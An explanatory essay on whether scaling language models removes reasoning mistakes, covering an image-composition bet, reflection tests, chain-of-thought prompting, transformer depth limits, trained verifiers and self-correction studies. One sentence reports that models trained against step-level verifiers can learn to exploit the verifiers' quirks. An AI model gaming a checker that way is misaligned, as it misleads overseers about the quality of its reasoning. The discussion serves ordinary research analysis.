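OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 usually drew the right objects but muddled the relations between them. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected slightly better models to fix this. A reader called Vitor replied that the problem reflected a fundamental limitation of these systems, and in June 2022 they bet $100 on it.

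On 1 June 2025, the best image model available would get ten tries at each of five scenes. One, in the style of stained glass, was a library scene in which a raven perches on a woman's shoulder and holds a key in its beak. Alexander would win if the model got at least three scenes right in every detail, and Gwern would settle any dispute.

Three months later Alexander announced, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, that Google's Imagen had done it. Imagen did not draw people, so he had asked for robots instead. He accepted its pictures of a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail and a robot farmer with a red basketball. Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its workers to judge the pictures. Only the cat clearly passed. The workers split evenly over whether a globe on the llama's rear counted as a bell on its tail, and none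 thought the robot looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim to have won the bet.

In January 2024 Surge AI tested OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which passed two of five. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Edwin Chen reported that it still couldn't draw a fox in lipstick, but he expected some model to succeed by 2025. Late in 2024 *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave a newer Google model four out of five, though Alexander counted three. Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that on the day itself OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

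Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, conceded the bet but denied that image models had mastered this kind of composition. The five prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained on them. Within minutes he found new prompts that GPT-4o got wrong. One asked for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a three-headed bear, and in four attempts GPT-4o never drew them all correctly. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. They may be getting harder to find, though the evidence here is a single example. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut, who is riding a pelican, which is riding a bicycle.

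Alexander, the leading defender of scaling, had also found a failure. GPT-4o couldn't draw a fox that wore lipstick, held a basketball, read a newspaper and carried a raven with a key in its mouth. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and thought a system might avoid the problem by drawing part of the picture, checking the prompt and then continuing. He didn't know whether this checking would emerge from more training or whether engineers would have to add it.

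The bet is poor evidence about scale in particular, because DALL-E 2 and Imagen differed in more than size. DALL-E 2 had learned to connect words with pictures by matching captions to images, which a model can often do from the right words in any order. Imagen took its understanding of the prompt from a language model trained on ordinary text. Vitor lost because image models improved a great deal in three years, but the bet doesn't show how much of that improvement came from making them bigger.

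### Reflection tests on models of different sizes

In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) studied more systematically how mistakes change with model size. They gave a range of models 150 puzzles based on Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test and 50 trick questions like the one about Moses and the Ark. Michal Kosinski joined them as an author on the version in *Nature Computational Science*.

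Hagendorff and Fabi's assistants wrote new puzzles so that models couldn't recall the famous ones. In one example, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The rice cooker costs $80, but the tempting answer is $160. Hagendorff and Fabi sorted the models' replies into correct answers, tempting wrong answers and everything else.

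The smallest models, including GPT-1 and GPT-2, mostly produced nonsense, and 81% of their replies fell into the last group. As models grew, they increasingly made the human mistake of giving the tempting answer. BLOOM gave it 56% of the time, LLaMA 63%, and the largest GPT-3 models 84.5%.

Like Constantin's inattentive reader, one version of GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) had what it needed to catch its mistakes but didn't use it. When asked where whales have their gills, it answered that they were on the sides of the head, just behind the blowholes. Hagendorff and Fabi checked separately and found that it had the knowledge to spot the false assumption in every trick question. It also solved all the rice-cooker puzzles once they removed the misleading phrase "more than".

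The bat-and-ball question poses a problem for Gwern's claim that truth predicts text best "because truth is one and error many", since 68% of people give the same wrong answer. Where people's writing contains popular mistakes, learning them helps a model predict that writing.

Then the pattern changed abruptly. That version of GPT-3 got 10.5% of the 200 items right, while ChatGPT got 79.5% and GPT-4 got 97%. OpenAI hadn't published enough about the newer models for anyone to say why, but Hagendorff and Fabi thought it had probably trained them on step-by-step reasoning. Their experiments show that the older model could do far better without being made larger. Asking it to think step by step raised its score on the mathematical puzzles only from 5% to 18%. But when they put 45 solved examples before each question, it got 77.5% of all the items right, about the same as ChatGPT.

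The usual objection to such results is that the questions were in the training data. The new wording rules out recall of the exact text, but the rice-cooker puzzle is still the bat-and-ball puzzle with different numbers. A model trained on hundreds of explanations of the original could recognise the type of puzzle and apply the same method, and the success of the 45 examples suggests that this works well. Hagendorff and Fabi had also published their items with an earlier study, so a later model might have been trained on them.

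The trick questions are better evidence, because no single method solves them all. GPT-3 missed the false assumption in 72% of them, ChatGPT in 16% and GPT-4 in 8%. The improvement could have come from size, but it could equally have come from training the models to challenge bad questions, which people rarely do in ordinary conversation.

### What follows from training on the next token

Some people think next-token prediction itself limits what a language model can do, however large the network. They call such models "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Bender and her colleagues argue that a language model stitches together linguistic forms according to how they combined in its training data, without reference to meaning, and that readers supply any meaning they find in the output.

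This could be a claim about meaning or about performance. If meaning requires an intention to communicate, a program might lack it and still solve every problem it is given, so the claim about meaning doesn't tell us whether larger models stop making mistakes. The claim that models can only rearrange what they have read does make a prediction about performance, and GPT-4's score on freshly written puzzles counts against it. If applying a known method to new numbers still counts as rearranging, then so does much of what people do in a maths exam.

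Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose someone picks two prime numbers, multiplies them and writes "54,173,879 = 6,841 × 7,919". The writer only had to multiply, but a model that has read as far as the equals sign must factor the number to predict the rest, which is much harder. Similarly, a scientist can run an experiment and copy down the result, while someone predicting the next line of the paper has to know how the experiment would turn out. So the training objective still rewards improvement after a model matches the people who wrote its training text.

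The model may still never learn to factor numbers. Nobody knows a practical way to factor the product of large enough primes, so the digits of those factors might as well be random. Learning to factor smaller numbers would slightly reduce the loss on a few rare lines of text, but the same capacity might reduce it more if used for facts about football.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (February 2026), Alexander also objects to the "just a predictor" argument on the grounds that the process that shaped a system doesn't tell us what goes on inside it. Evolution selected people for surviving and reproducing, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproducing. Many neuroscientists also think the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input, and nobody concludes from this that people only predict.

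His example is how Anthropic's model Claude decides where to break a line of text. Anthropic researchers found that Claude tracks its position in the line using helix-shaped patterns in a six-dimensional space, and rotates these patterns to compare quantities. It uses this method to predict the next token, rather than looking up which token tends to follow the last one.

Alexander is right about this, but knowing when a line is full resembles what Constantin called effortless thought. The example shows that training can build an unexpected mechanism, but not that it has built one for noticing mistakes. The comparison with evolution also supports both sides, because selection for reproduction produced people who can do algebra and many other animals that can't.

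Yudkowsky and Alexander refute the idea that next-token prediction limits what a model can learn, but neither shows that training will find a particular ability with a feasible amount of computing power. By the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured, halving the loss takes about a million times (2^20) as much computing power, even before accounting for the floor below which the loss cannot fall. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* raises the possibility that most of the abilities people want lie just above that floor, where differences in loss are too small to tell from noise without far larger test sets. Enlarging the models might produce self-checking if it lies one or two steps further down the curve, but won't in practice if it lies just above the floor.

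## 2022 to 2025: written reasoning steps and the limits of a fixed number of layers

GPT-3 did better on Hagendorff and Fabi's puzzles when told to think step by step. The instruction comes from research in the first half of 2022, which found that large models solve many more multi-step problems if they write out their working before answering. That July, two computer scientists proved a limit on what a network like GPT-3 can work out before it writes anything. People who thought scaling must fail had needed a premise like this since 2019.

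### Prompts with the working written out

Researchers usually tested a model by putting a few questions and answers in the prompt, followed by a new question. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the reasoning steps to each example answer. One example asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two cans of three. The usual prompt gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought prompt first explains that two cans of three make six balls, and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys six more. It answered 27 after the usual prompt. After the chain-of-thought prompt, it worked out that 3 apples were left, added 6 and answered 9.

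They wrote eight such examples by hand and did no further training. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the examples raised the score of the largest version of Google's PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. The previous record, 55%, was set by a GPT-3 model trained for such problems and paired with a verifier, a second model that judges answers. The gains came from problems with several steps. On one multi-step set, PaLM's score rose from 42.2% to 94.7%, but on single-step problems it was 94.1% with or without the examples' written steps.

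Wei and colleagues also tested why the method works, using a Google model called LaMDA, which scored 6.5% without written steps and 14.3% with them. To test whether the extra tokens simply gave the network more time to compute, they had it write a row of dots before the answer, and it scored 6.4%. They also put the explanation after the answer, to test whether it worked by helping the network retrieve relevant facts, and the score was 6.1%. The steps apparently have to contain something useful and come before the answer.

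Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that a model doesn't need the examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let a version of GPT-3 write its reasoning, and then prompted it for the final answer. Its score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on the multi-step problems and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight worked examples did better, with 93.0% and 48.7%. The phrase didn't help with everyday common sense. It contains no information about arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of the ability the phrase brought out.

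Writing out reasoning steps is more like effortful thought than anything GPT-2 did, but it isn't error-checking. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions and judged 46% of them almost correct, with errors such as a slip in calculation or a missing step. LaMDA also got one problem right by accident. The problem asked how many of 36 penguins are still sunbathing after a third go swimming and another third go inside to eat. LaMDA worked out that 12 had gone to eat and gave that as its answer, without doing the final subtraction, which also gives 12.

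### Why small models didn't benefit

Written steps made small models worse. These are the scores on GSM8K from Wei and colleagues:

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
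| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, or babbled, in Hanson's terms. Larger models got more of the individual steps right. Asked how many six-inch pieces someone can cut from four feet of wire, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and got 24. The largest PaLM converted four feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and got 8.

Wei and colleagues put the threshold at around 100 billion parameters, but their own results don't quite fit that, since the middle-sized PaLM tripled its score. The threshold also applied only to the models of 2022, which had to pick up the method from a prompt. Developers have since trained much smaller models to write useful chains of thought, so 100 billion is no longer the minimum size for reasoning in writing. The more modest finding that still holds is that written steps help only if the model usually gets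 each step right, and in 2022 the way to achieve that was to make the model bigger.

### What a network can work out before it writes

A transformer layer updates every position in the text at once, so one position cannot use another's new result until the next layer. A network with 48 layers therefore performs roughly 48 rounds of work in sequence before it picks a token. The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of operations in which each operation needs the result of the one before.

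Many problems need very little serial depth. A committee of a thousand can find out in a single round whether a motion has 600 votes, because everyone can raise a hand at once. Theorists model this with a threshold gate, which takes any number of yes-or-no inputs and outputs "yes" if at least k of them are "yes". The class TC0 consists of the problems that circuits of these gates can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input gets. The number of gates may grow with the input, but only as fast as some fixed power of its length.

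Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer answering in one forward pass can't solve anything outside TC⁰. They assumed that the numbers inside the network have "logarithmic precision", meaning their length in bits grows with the logarithm of the input length. For a million tokens, that is some small multiple of 20 bits, which is enough to point to any position in the text but not to store the whole text. The limit doesn't depend much on this assumption. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended it to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice, and according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

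The limit comes from how much transformers compute in parallel, which also made them successful because it lets developers train them quickly on enormous amounts of text. Adding parameters without adding layers doesn't remove the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any equally parallel design will have similar limits, and they call this a potential weakness of scaling itself. They also mention, without evidence, that the limit could help if having fewer possible solutions to search through makes learning easier.

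### Five cups and a list of swaps

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row. Someone swaps the first and third cups, which gives C B A D E. Swapping the third and fourth gives C B D A E, and swapping the first and fifth gives E B D A C. A network reads a long list of such swaps and has to name the final order straight away.

With two cups, there is a shortcut. The cups have changed places if the number of swaps is odd, and threshold gates are good at counting, so the length of the list doesn't matter. The same shortcut works for one of Wei and colleagues' tests, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after various people have or haven't flipped it. More complicated shortcuts exist for three and four cups, but nobody has found one for five.

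There is probably no fixed-depth threshold circuit for following five cups. The class NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the input length. Following five cups is one of the hardest problems in NC1, in the sense that a fixed-depth threshold circuit for it would give us one for every other problem in the class, making TC0 and NC1 the same. Theorists generally think the two classes are different, but nobody has proved it. So the claim that a fixed number of layers can't follow five cups through a list of any length rests on a widely held conjecture.

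The problem becomes easy if the model writes down the order after each swap. To produce the next order, it only has to find the last one it wrote and apply the next swap on the list. Five cups have 120 possible orders and there are 10 possible swaps, so a table of 1,200 entries covers every case. A few layers can do this, however long the list is.

### How much written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved this for every task that, like the cups, involves tracking one of a fixed number of states. To write its seventh order, the model has to find the seventh swap, which is difficult because attention works by averaging and so produces fractions like 1/7 rather than whole numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by representing each count x as the vector (x, 1, −x, −1), scaled to length one. Multiplying all four entries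 by the same positive number doesn't change the vector's direction, so the denominators drop out. Two such vectors have an inner product of exactly 1 only if their counts are equal, so attention can pick out the swap whose number matches.

Their main result says how much a model gains from writing t(n) steps for an input of length n:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²), ignoring logarithmic factors on the right

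CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) steps, and TIME is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in the given time. The left half is true because each written token can record one step of the machine, including what the machine wrote in its memory and where it moved. To read a memory cell, the transformer finds the most recent token that changed it. The right half is true because a computer can simulate the transformer by going through every pair of tokens.

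If the number of steps can be any fixed power of n, both ends of the formula become P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Transformers with that many steps can therefore solve exactly the problems in P, which include sorting, finding routes and solving systems of linear equations. A number of steps proportional to n is enough for the cups. A number that grows only with log n adds very little, and Merrill and Sabharwal couldn't find a concrete problem where it would help.

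However, P includes algorithms that take n³ steps, which for an input of 1,000 tokens means writing a billion tokens. They concede that running so many forward passes with a large model is probably impractical.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for two tasks from school mathematics, evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can directly answer problems of every length, unless its width grows faster than any power of that length. But when the transformer writes out its working in ordinary notation, one operation at a time, five layers are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations, at any length. Each written token becomes input to the first layer, so what they call the "effective depth"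 grows with the length of the solution.

They also found that a recurrent network of fixed size, unlike a transformer, can't do these tasks in the same written format. It has to carry everything it needs in a fixed amount of memory, while a transformer can look back at all the text so far.

Wei and colleagues' experiment with dots fits this theory. A row of dots gives the network more positions to compute at, but because every dot is the same, the dots can't carry intermediate results back to the bottom layer. They add parallel computation without adding sequential steps.

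### Letting the depth grow with the input

Tracking the cups also has a partial shortcut that involves no writing. Combining each neighbouring pair in a list of 1,024 swaps into a single rearrangement leaves 512 rearrangements. Combining neighbours again leaves 256, and after ten rounds one rearrangement takes the cups from start to finish. This works because grouping the swaps differently doesn't change the result, as long as they stay in the same order. Each round halves the list, so n swaps take about log₂ n rounds, and all the combining within a round can happen at once.

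Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that transformers can do this for lists of length n with at most 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. By that formula, a 32-layer network can follow up to 64 swaps and an 80-layer network up to 262,144. They give 107 and about 440,000, apparently because they didn't round. A single network can also handle lists of any length if it repeats a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and then runs nine more layers.

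They checked the theory by training ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five items. For each network, they measured how far into a sequence it stayed at least 95% accurate. Doubling that distance took 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the proof. On their fitted line, six layers reach about 23 rearrangements and 24 layers about 310. Doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven rearrangements. At that rate, a six-layer network would have to be hundreds of trillions of units wide to match one with 24 layers. Kaplan and colleagues had found that a network's shape hardly affects its average loss on web text, but on this task shape largely determines how long a sequence the network can handle.

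Another of their results concerns whether a network of points contains a route from one point to another, which is a reasonable stand-in for following a long chain of inferences. In principle, 32 layers are enough to determine this for 128 points, and 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion. The result has limited practical use because the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space for n points, which is about 2 million tokens for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion.

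Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that adding depth is more efficient than adding written steps. For a list of a million swaps, repeating the block 20 times is enough, while 20 written steps leave the model inside TC0. But under another standard conjecture, networks whose depth grows only logarithmically can't solve systems of linear equations in general, while a transformer that writes polynomially many steps can.

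### What this means for real models

The negative results apply directly to trained models, since training can't find parameters that don't exist. But as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, the positive results don't guarantee that training will find the parameters that would follow the cups perfectly. Some evidence from narrow tasks is encouraging. When Feng and colleagues trained transformers on two mathematical tasks and two other standard problems, the ones that answered directly mostly scored below 60%, while those that learned from step-by-step solutions did the tasks consistently and could handle longer problems than they had trained on. But a model that learns from the web doesn't get millions of neat demonstrations of one procedure. The proofs also assume that the network carries out every step perfectly, whereas a real model sometimes writes a wrong order, which is likely to make every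 later one wrong too.

The depth limit also doesn't explain most of the failures that people noticed in 2022. Kojima and colleagues tested GPT-3 on stories in which people repeatedly swap three objects. It scored 31.3% when it answered directly, which is about chance, and 52.4% when it wrote out its steps. Tracking three objects has a shortcut that would let a network of fixed depth follow any number of swaps, but GPT-3 hadn't learned to do this. Written steps probably helped because ordinary text contains many examples of small steps and few of people jumping straight to the end of a long calculation.

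If the conjecture is right, the theorems show that some problems are too long for any given network to answer without writing out intermediate steps. The 2022 proof explicitly excludes models that read their own output, as language models normally do, so it doesn't follow that transformers can't reason, though people sometimes conclude this.

Adding layers is hard to classify as either scaling or a change in architecture. Going from 32 layers to 80 scales a model up and lets it follow a much longer list, but the list's length is still limited. To follow a list of any length, the network has to repeat its layers more times for longer inputs, as looped transformers do, which is a change in architecture. People who expect more from bigger networks and people who want a new design can therefore both cite the same mathematics.

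A network needs far fewer layers to check written steps than to find the answer without writing any. Suppose a model has written down the order of the cups after each of 10,000 swaps. To check the list, a network has to test whether each order follows from the one before it. None of these 10,000 tests depends on the result of another, so the network can run them all at once and then check whether any failed. Even a network that couldn't give the final order without written steps could therefore, in principle, find a slip anywhere in the list in a single forward pass. If models that write out their reasoning still miss such slips, a shortage of layers isn't the reason.

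## 2023 to 2026: asking models to find their own mistakes

Some researchers tried to catch mistakes in a model's written reasoning by training a second network to judge solutions. Others asked the model to recheck its own work.

### Training a separate checker

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, compared a trained checker with a larger model. They created GSM8K, the school maths problems that Wei and colleagues later used, and trained versions of GPT-3 on 7,500 of them. Accuracy rose slowly with model size. A naive extrapolation suggested that solving 80% of the problems would take 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 had. One wrong step can ruin a solution, and Cobbe and colleagues thought a model that writes one token at a time had no way to correct its errors.

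To build a verifier, researchers had a trained model write 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a copy of the model to predict the labels. For a new problem, the first model writes 100 solutions, and the software returns the one the verifier rates most likely to be correct. One problem asks how much food three German shepherds and two bulldogs eat in a week, if each shepherd eats 5 kilograms a day and each bulldog eats 3. A model with 6 billion parameters, answering once, multiplied 5 by 7 and 2 by 7 and got 49. With a verifier, a model of the same size got the correct answer, 147.

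With the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter model and its verifier slightly outperformed the 175-billion-parameter model on its own. Adding the verifier therefore improved performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in size. But going by parameter counts, writing and judging 100 solutions with the small model takes about seven times as much computing as writing one with the large model.

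Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on rough cues, because a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Accuracy also stopped improving at about 400 solutions per problem and then fell, probably because a bigger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

Labelling solutions by their final answers also rewards luck. LaMDA's accidental success with the sunbathing penguins would count as a correct solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, instead paid people to judge individual steps, up to the first wrong one. They collected about 800,000 labels on solutions to problems from MATH, a harder set than GSM8K, and used them to train a verifier based on GPT-4. It estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the score for the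 whole solution is the product:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.10, the score falls to 0.08.

This verifier picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing among up to 1,860 attempts at each. Lightman and colleagues also tested it on more than 200 questions from exams released after OpenAI had gathered the model's training data. Choosing among 100 attempts, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The comparison between the two verifiers is imperfect because they were trained on different solutions, but training on step labels also worked better than training on final answers when smaller models used identical solutions.

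The step-level verifier is an ordinary transformer that marks a whole solution in one forward pass, so it needed no new architecture. Building it took a great deal of human labour, though, and its skill may not extend far. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that such verifiers typically fail to generalise to maths harder than GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models acting as critics. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that a model trained to score well with a step-level verifier can learn to exploit the verifier's quirks without reasoning any better.

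### Asking the same model to look again

Another approach is to have the model check its own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this with no outside help, which they called intrinsic self-correction. They used three separate prompts to have the model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and improve the answer based on the problems it had found. They then repeated the review. Besides GSM8K, they used CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

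| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | CommonsenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
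| Llama 2 (70B) | CommonsenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

No model ended up with a higher score than it started with. Some of the drops are tiny. Every model except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per test, and GPT-4 Turbo finished GSM8K with three fewer correct answers than it had at the start. Llama 2's drops are far too large to be chance.

Sometimes the review worked. In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests twice, then caught the error on review. In another problem, it correctly calculated that a month of yogurt costs $75, but on review it reported a nonexistent mistake and changed the answer to a wrong one.

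Scores for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 fell even when they were told that the answer could be correct or incorrect, and two other wordings didn't help either. Telling a model to find problems implies that there are some, which might explain the false alarms but doesn't seem to account for these lower scores.

Huang and colleagues concluded that language models can't properly judge whether their reasoning is correct. That fits Llama 2 better than GPT-4, for an arithmetical reason. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, give a formula for the effect of revising every answer:

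change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × d

Here a is the accuracy before the review, r is the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and d is the share of right answers that it spoils. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on GSM8K, so to break even it had to repair wrong answers at about 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. A model that repaired 40% of its wrong answers and spoiled 2% of its right ones would still have lost slightly. Llama 2 started at 62% and needed a ratio of 1.6, but its actual ratio was far lower.

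### Where the earlier gains came from

Several earlier papers had reported that self-correction worked. Huang and colleagues traced the gains in two of them to the use of the answer key. In those experiments, software compared each answer with the correct one and prompted the model to revise only the wrong ones, so the model had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. With this procedure, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA.

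The second result is much less impressive when compared with random guessing. CommonsenseQA questions have five options each. If GPT-3.5 had picked at random from the options it hadn't tried each time its answer was rejected, two rounds would have fixed half of its errors and raised its accuracy to 87.9%.

Another method has several copies of a model debate one another's answers. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with a single answer and 83.0% after three copies had debated for two rounds, which takes nine responses. A majority vote over nine independent answers, with no criticism between copies, scored 88.2%.

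A third kind of gain came from an incomplete first prompt. In one experiment, models had to write text that used all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original instructions didn't clearly say "all". In the review step, the models had to identify the missing concepts, and the score improved. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt and 75.1% after review.

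### Finding an error and fixing it

A failed review could mean that the model didn't notice the error or that it couldn't repair it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues separated these possibilities in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of task, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. They then asked several models to identify the first wrong step or report that there was none.

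The errors are easy to see. In one solution, PaLM 2, asked to sort four words, leaves out "hypochlorite" in the fourth step, though the word reappears in the final answer, which is correct. People with no special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the five models, correctly located the mistake, or correctly found none, in only 52.9% of cases.

Closer checking didn't always help. When GPT-4 checked solutions by answering yes or no for each step, it scored 67.7% on logical deduction. When it reasoned about each step separately, that score fell to 10.3%, though it scored 90.7% on problems about tracking swapped objects. More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of good steps, it will reject nearly half of all flawless 12-step solutions.

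When Tyen and colleagues told a model where the first mistake was and had it continue from there, its accuracy improved on all five tasks. They concluded that models could fix errors but couldn't find them. However, the hint also revealed which solutions contained a mistake, much like the answer key in the earlier experiments. It didn't supply the right answer, so the model must have been able to work that out. A small classifier trained on other tasks located mistakes better than a large model did when prompted, which again suggests that finding errors depends heavily on training.

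According to Chen and colleagues' summary, a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues reached the same diagnosis, finding that self-correction repeatedly depends on reliable error detection. Outside feedback can provide that detection. For example, if a program fails a test, the model learns that its code is wrong and often gets an error message that shows where.

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, splits the process further, into detecting that an error exists, locating it and correcting it. GPT-3.5 flagged 82% of its wrong solutions and corrected 27%, while Claude 3 Haiku flagged 10% and corrected 29%. Perhaps Haiku solved the problems again without detecting its original errors. The experiment covers only solutions that were already wrong, so a model that rejects everything would score 100% on detection, and the results don't measure how many right answers the same prompts would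 have made wrong.

Li's main claim is that stronger models make deeper errors and so correct a smaller share of them. The evidence comes from DeepSeek-Chat, which solved 94% of the problems but corrected only 5 of its 30 errors. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the rates of both weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Haiku. Hints about where the error was lowered the correction rates of those two models, but this doesn't contradict Tyen and colleagues, because Li's hints were the models' own guesses. All three models were well behind the best available by 2026.

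### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025) found that models often fix an error in the user's message but miss the same error in their own output, which he called the self-correction blind spot. Adding "Wait" after the faulty output made models much more likely to correct it.

"Wait" carries so little information that, as with "Let's think step by step", it can only have brought out an ability that the model already had but did not habitually use. Next-token prediction may explain why. People usually fix their mistakes before publishing, so in most text a statement is followed by something that builds on it, but after "Wait" the most likely continuation is an objection.

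But "Wait" does give the model some information, because it suggests that something is wrong. GPT-3.5 abandoned its correct answer about the yogurt after reviewing it, so a fair test of such a hint has to include correct answers too. The blind spot also can't explain every missed mistake, since GPT-4 failed to locate nearly half of the mistakes in solutions that PaLM 2 had written.

Newer models are much better at finding mistakes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave the test by Tyen and colleagues to reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 located between 64% and 92% of the mistakes, depending on the task, compared with the 17% to 62% they list for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figures come from asking for the location straight away, which exaggerates the difference. On the task about swapped objects, o3 scored 92.0%, only slightly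 above the 90.7% that GPT-4 reached by reasoning about each step. On the other four tasks, o3 leads GPT-4's best prompt by between 15 and 47 points.

Size alone doesn't account for the improvement. Two versions of Qwen3 have the same 30 billion parameters, but Alibaba trained only one of them to reason at length before answering. That version located 50.8% of the mistakes in word sorting, while the other located only 2.8%. But on arithmetic they scored almost the same, at 76.4% and 76.0%.

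von Recum and colleagues also tested whether reasoning models recover from errors in their own working. They took correct chains of thought from nine models, inserted a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or some other disturbance, and let the same model continue. The models usually still reached the right answer. They had already solved every one of these problems, though, so the experiment says little about errors at the edge of a model's ability.

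Expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check" often came before a model recovered from a mistake. When another model paraphrased the reasoning, keeping its content but removing many of these expressions, accuracy fell. Paraphrasing also changes other features of style, so this doesn't prove that removing the doubt caused the drop. But the result fits the idea that checking is partly a writing habit, which some models have learned and others show only when a user prompts them.

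### Formatting errors that look like reasoning errors

Many of these experiments rely on a program that finds the final answer in the model's text. If a model solves the problem but runs out of space before stating the answer, the program marks it wrong. If the model then states that same answer during a review, its score goes up as if it had corrected its reasoning. If the first answer is readable but the revised one gets cut off, the score goes down as if the review had introduced a mistake.

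Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters by splitting the total change in accuracy into three parts:

total change = net gain between readable answers + unreadable answers that became readable and correct − correct answers that became unreadable

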